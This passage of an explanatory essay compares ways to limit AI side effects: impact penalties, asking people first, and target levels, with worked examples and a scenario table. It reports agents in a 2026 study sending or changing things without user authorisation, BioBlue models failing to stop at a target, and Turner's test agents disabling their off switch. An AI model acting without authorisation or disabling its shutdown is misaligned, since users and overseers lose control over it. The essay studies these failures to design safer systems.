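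Measuring physical quantities instead can penalize a harmless effect more than a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and gets a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that releases one tonne of poison over one that releases ten tonnes of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, since the plant would either shut down or risk releasing poison. The same sort of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a by-product, even if that took no extra effort.

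### Many machines, and the price of caution

An impact measure can also fail when many machines cause a harm together. Suppose 500 factories each release a kilogram of solvent a day into a river that can safely carry 100 kilograms. If any one factory stopped, the river would still carry 499 kilograms and its water would still be unsafe, so each factory's impact on the drinking water is close to zero compared with doing nothing. AIs running the factories could therefore poison the river even if each one measured its own impact perfectly.

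Companies would also want a low weight. The owner of the solar robot earns 10 if the weight is below $3/7$ and 7 if it is higher, so a cautious robot earns 30% less. That may be worth it if the garden belongs to the owner, but damage to neighbours is an externality, and an owner who accepts the lower income to prevent it may lose business to one who doesn't.

If a government required a minimum weight, it would also have to specify the other goals and the baseline. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the rule by choosing goals that its robots hardly ever affect.

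### Asking first

Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but which starts out unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it does something drastic, and to let people switch it off.

Suppose the solar robot gets no impact penalty but thinks there is a 40% chance that the family values its garden at 20, and a 60% chance that it values it at only 1. Paving is then worth $10-20=-10$ or $10-1=9$, which averages 1.4, while the rooftops are worth 7. If the robot asks, it can pave when the family doesn't mind and use the rooftops when it does, which is worth

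$$0.6\times9+0.4\times7=8.2.$$

Asking is therefore worth 1.2 more than the best choice without asking, so the robot should ask unless the downside of asking is greater than that. But the method depends on the robot being unsure about the right things. If it is wrongly 99% sure that the family doesn't care, asking is worth only 0.17 more, and it may pave without asking.

Current AI agents often don't ask the user before acting, even when instructed to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model changed or sent something without the user's authorisation. In one task, the user wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. On ambiguous tasks like this, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time.

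The rate of unauthorised actions over all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of the tasks. A policy of asking for confirmation cut these actions by 52% to 71% in the three models tested with it. It also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points, so companies would again have a commercial reason to leave it out. Training may not easily fix this, at least in small models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training agents on examples of mistakes, and none of the agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

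*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a theoretical design for a machine with five aims, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured by a version of AUP) and doing its task. The reward for the task is capped, and the aims are weighted so that this reward can never outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, such a machine always waits for a person to approve its action or switch it off.

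Approval protects people only if they know what they are approving. Nayebi's proof that the machine benefits people on average assumes that the person switches it off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping, given what that person knows. The delegates in Russell's story about the oceans don't think of oxygen, so they would approve the plan. The rule about truth doesn't necessarily help, because it requires whatever the machine tells people to be true but allows the machine to say nothing. A machine that volunteered the figure of 300 trillion tonnes of oxygen would be much safer.

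It also matters whom the machine asks. The AI that pumps groundwater would ask the farm's owner, who might well approve, but not the villagers whose wells would run dry. *Task Success Is Not Enough* likewise counts only actions that the user hasn't authorised. If a company told an AI to buy cropland and cover it with panels, every step would be authorised, so none would count. Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is a substitute for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and that practical systems that understood those interests well enough were still a long way off.

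Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having the machine ask people before taking any action with a high impact score. The solar robot would then ask before paving the garden but not before using the rooftops. This would spare people thousands of trivial questions, but the machine wouldn't ask about any harm that the impact measure misses.

### Aiming for enough

Designers could also give the machine a target instead of telling it to get as much as possible. Suppose the family needs only 7 units of power, and the solar robot earns nothing for producing more. Paving and rooftops then both earn 7, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer paving, though it would still need an impact penalty to favor the rooftops.

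A target works better when combined with an impact measure. With the original impacts of 8 and 1, the robot compares $7-8\lambda$ with $7-\lambda$, so it uses the rooftops at any weight above zero and below 7. Without the target, the designers needed a weight of at least $3/7$. The target removes the extra reward that had made the damage worthwhile. Nayebi also combines a limited task reward with an impact penalty, but ranks the two instead of looking for the right weight.

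This would help most when the harm comes from producing too much. If the farm AI had to grow a fixed amount of food that needed 4 million cubic metres of water a year, it would have no reason to pump 9 million, and the aquifer could stay at a steady level. But a thousand farms that each meet a modest target can still empty an aquifer. A target also doesn't limit how the AI reaches it, so an AI told to bring seawater to a particular acidity might still use up the water's oxygen.

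The machine also has to stop when it reaches the target, which the models in *BioBlue* sometimes failed to do. A more capable machine might keep checking its count, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. An impact penalty would discourage this checking only if it had a measurable impact.

The table applies the three methods to some of the earlier scenarios, assuming that each machine works as its designers intended.

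| Scenario | Impact penalty | Asking first | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vans in the city | Helps if it covers power for homes and hospitals | Helps if officials see who loses power | Helps if the grid can supply the target |
| Ocean repair | Helps if it covers oxygen | Helps if the machine mentions the oxygen | Hardly helps, since the reaction can meet the target |
| Polluting factories | Helps only if it covers people's health, and can miss combined harm | Hardly helps if only owners are asked | Limits each factory but not their number |
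| Panels on farmland | Can miss the combined effect of many sales | Hardly helps, since each farmer agrees to sell | Limits each company but not their number |
| Dyson swarm | Helps if it counts the machine's gains in power | Helps if people can still refuse | Helps if the target is modest |

The Dyson swarm would give a machine most of the Sun's light, which could help it with almost any goal, so a measure that counts only losses might give the swarm a small penalty. AUP should give it a very large one, because it penalises gains as well as losses. Turner chose to penalise both partly so that machines would let people switch them off. In his tests, agents penalised only for losing abilities disabled their off switch, because staying on didn't reduce their abilities. Agents using the full version of AUP didn't disable the switch, but those using a simpler version that couldn't look several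 steps ahead did.
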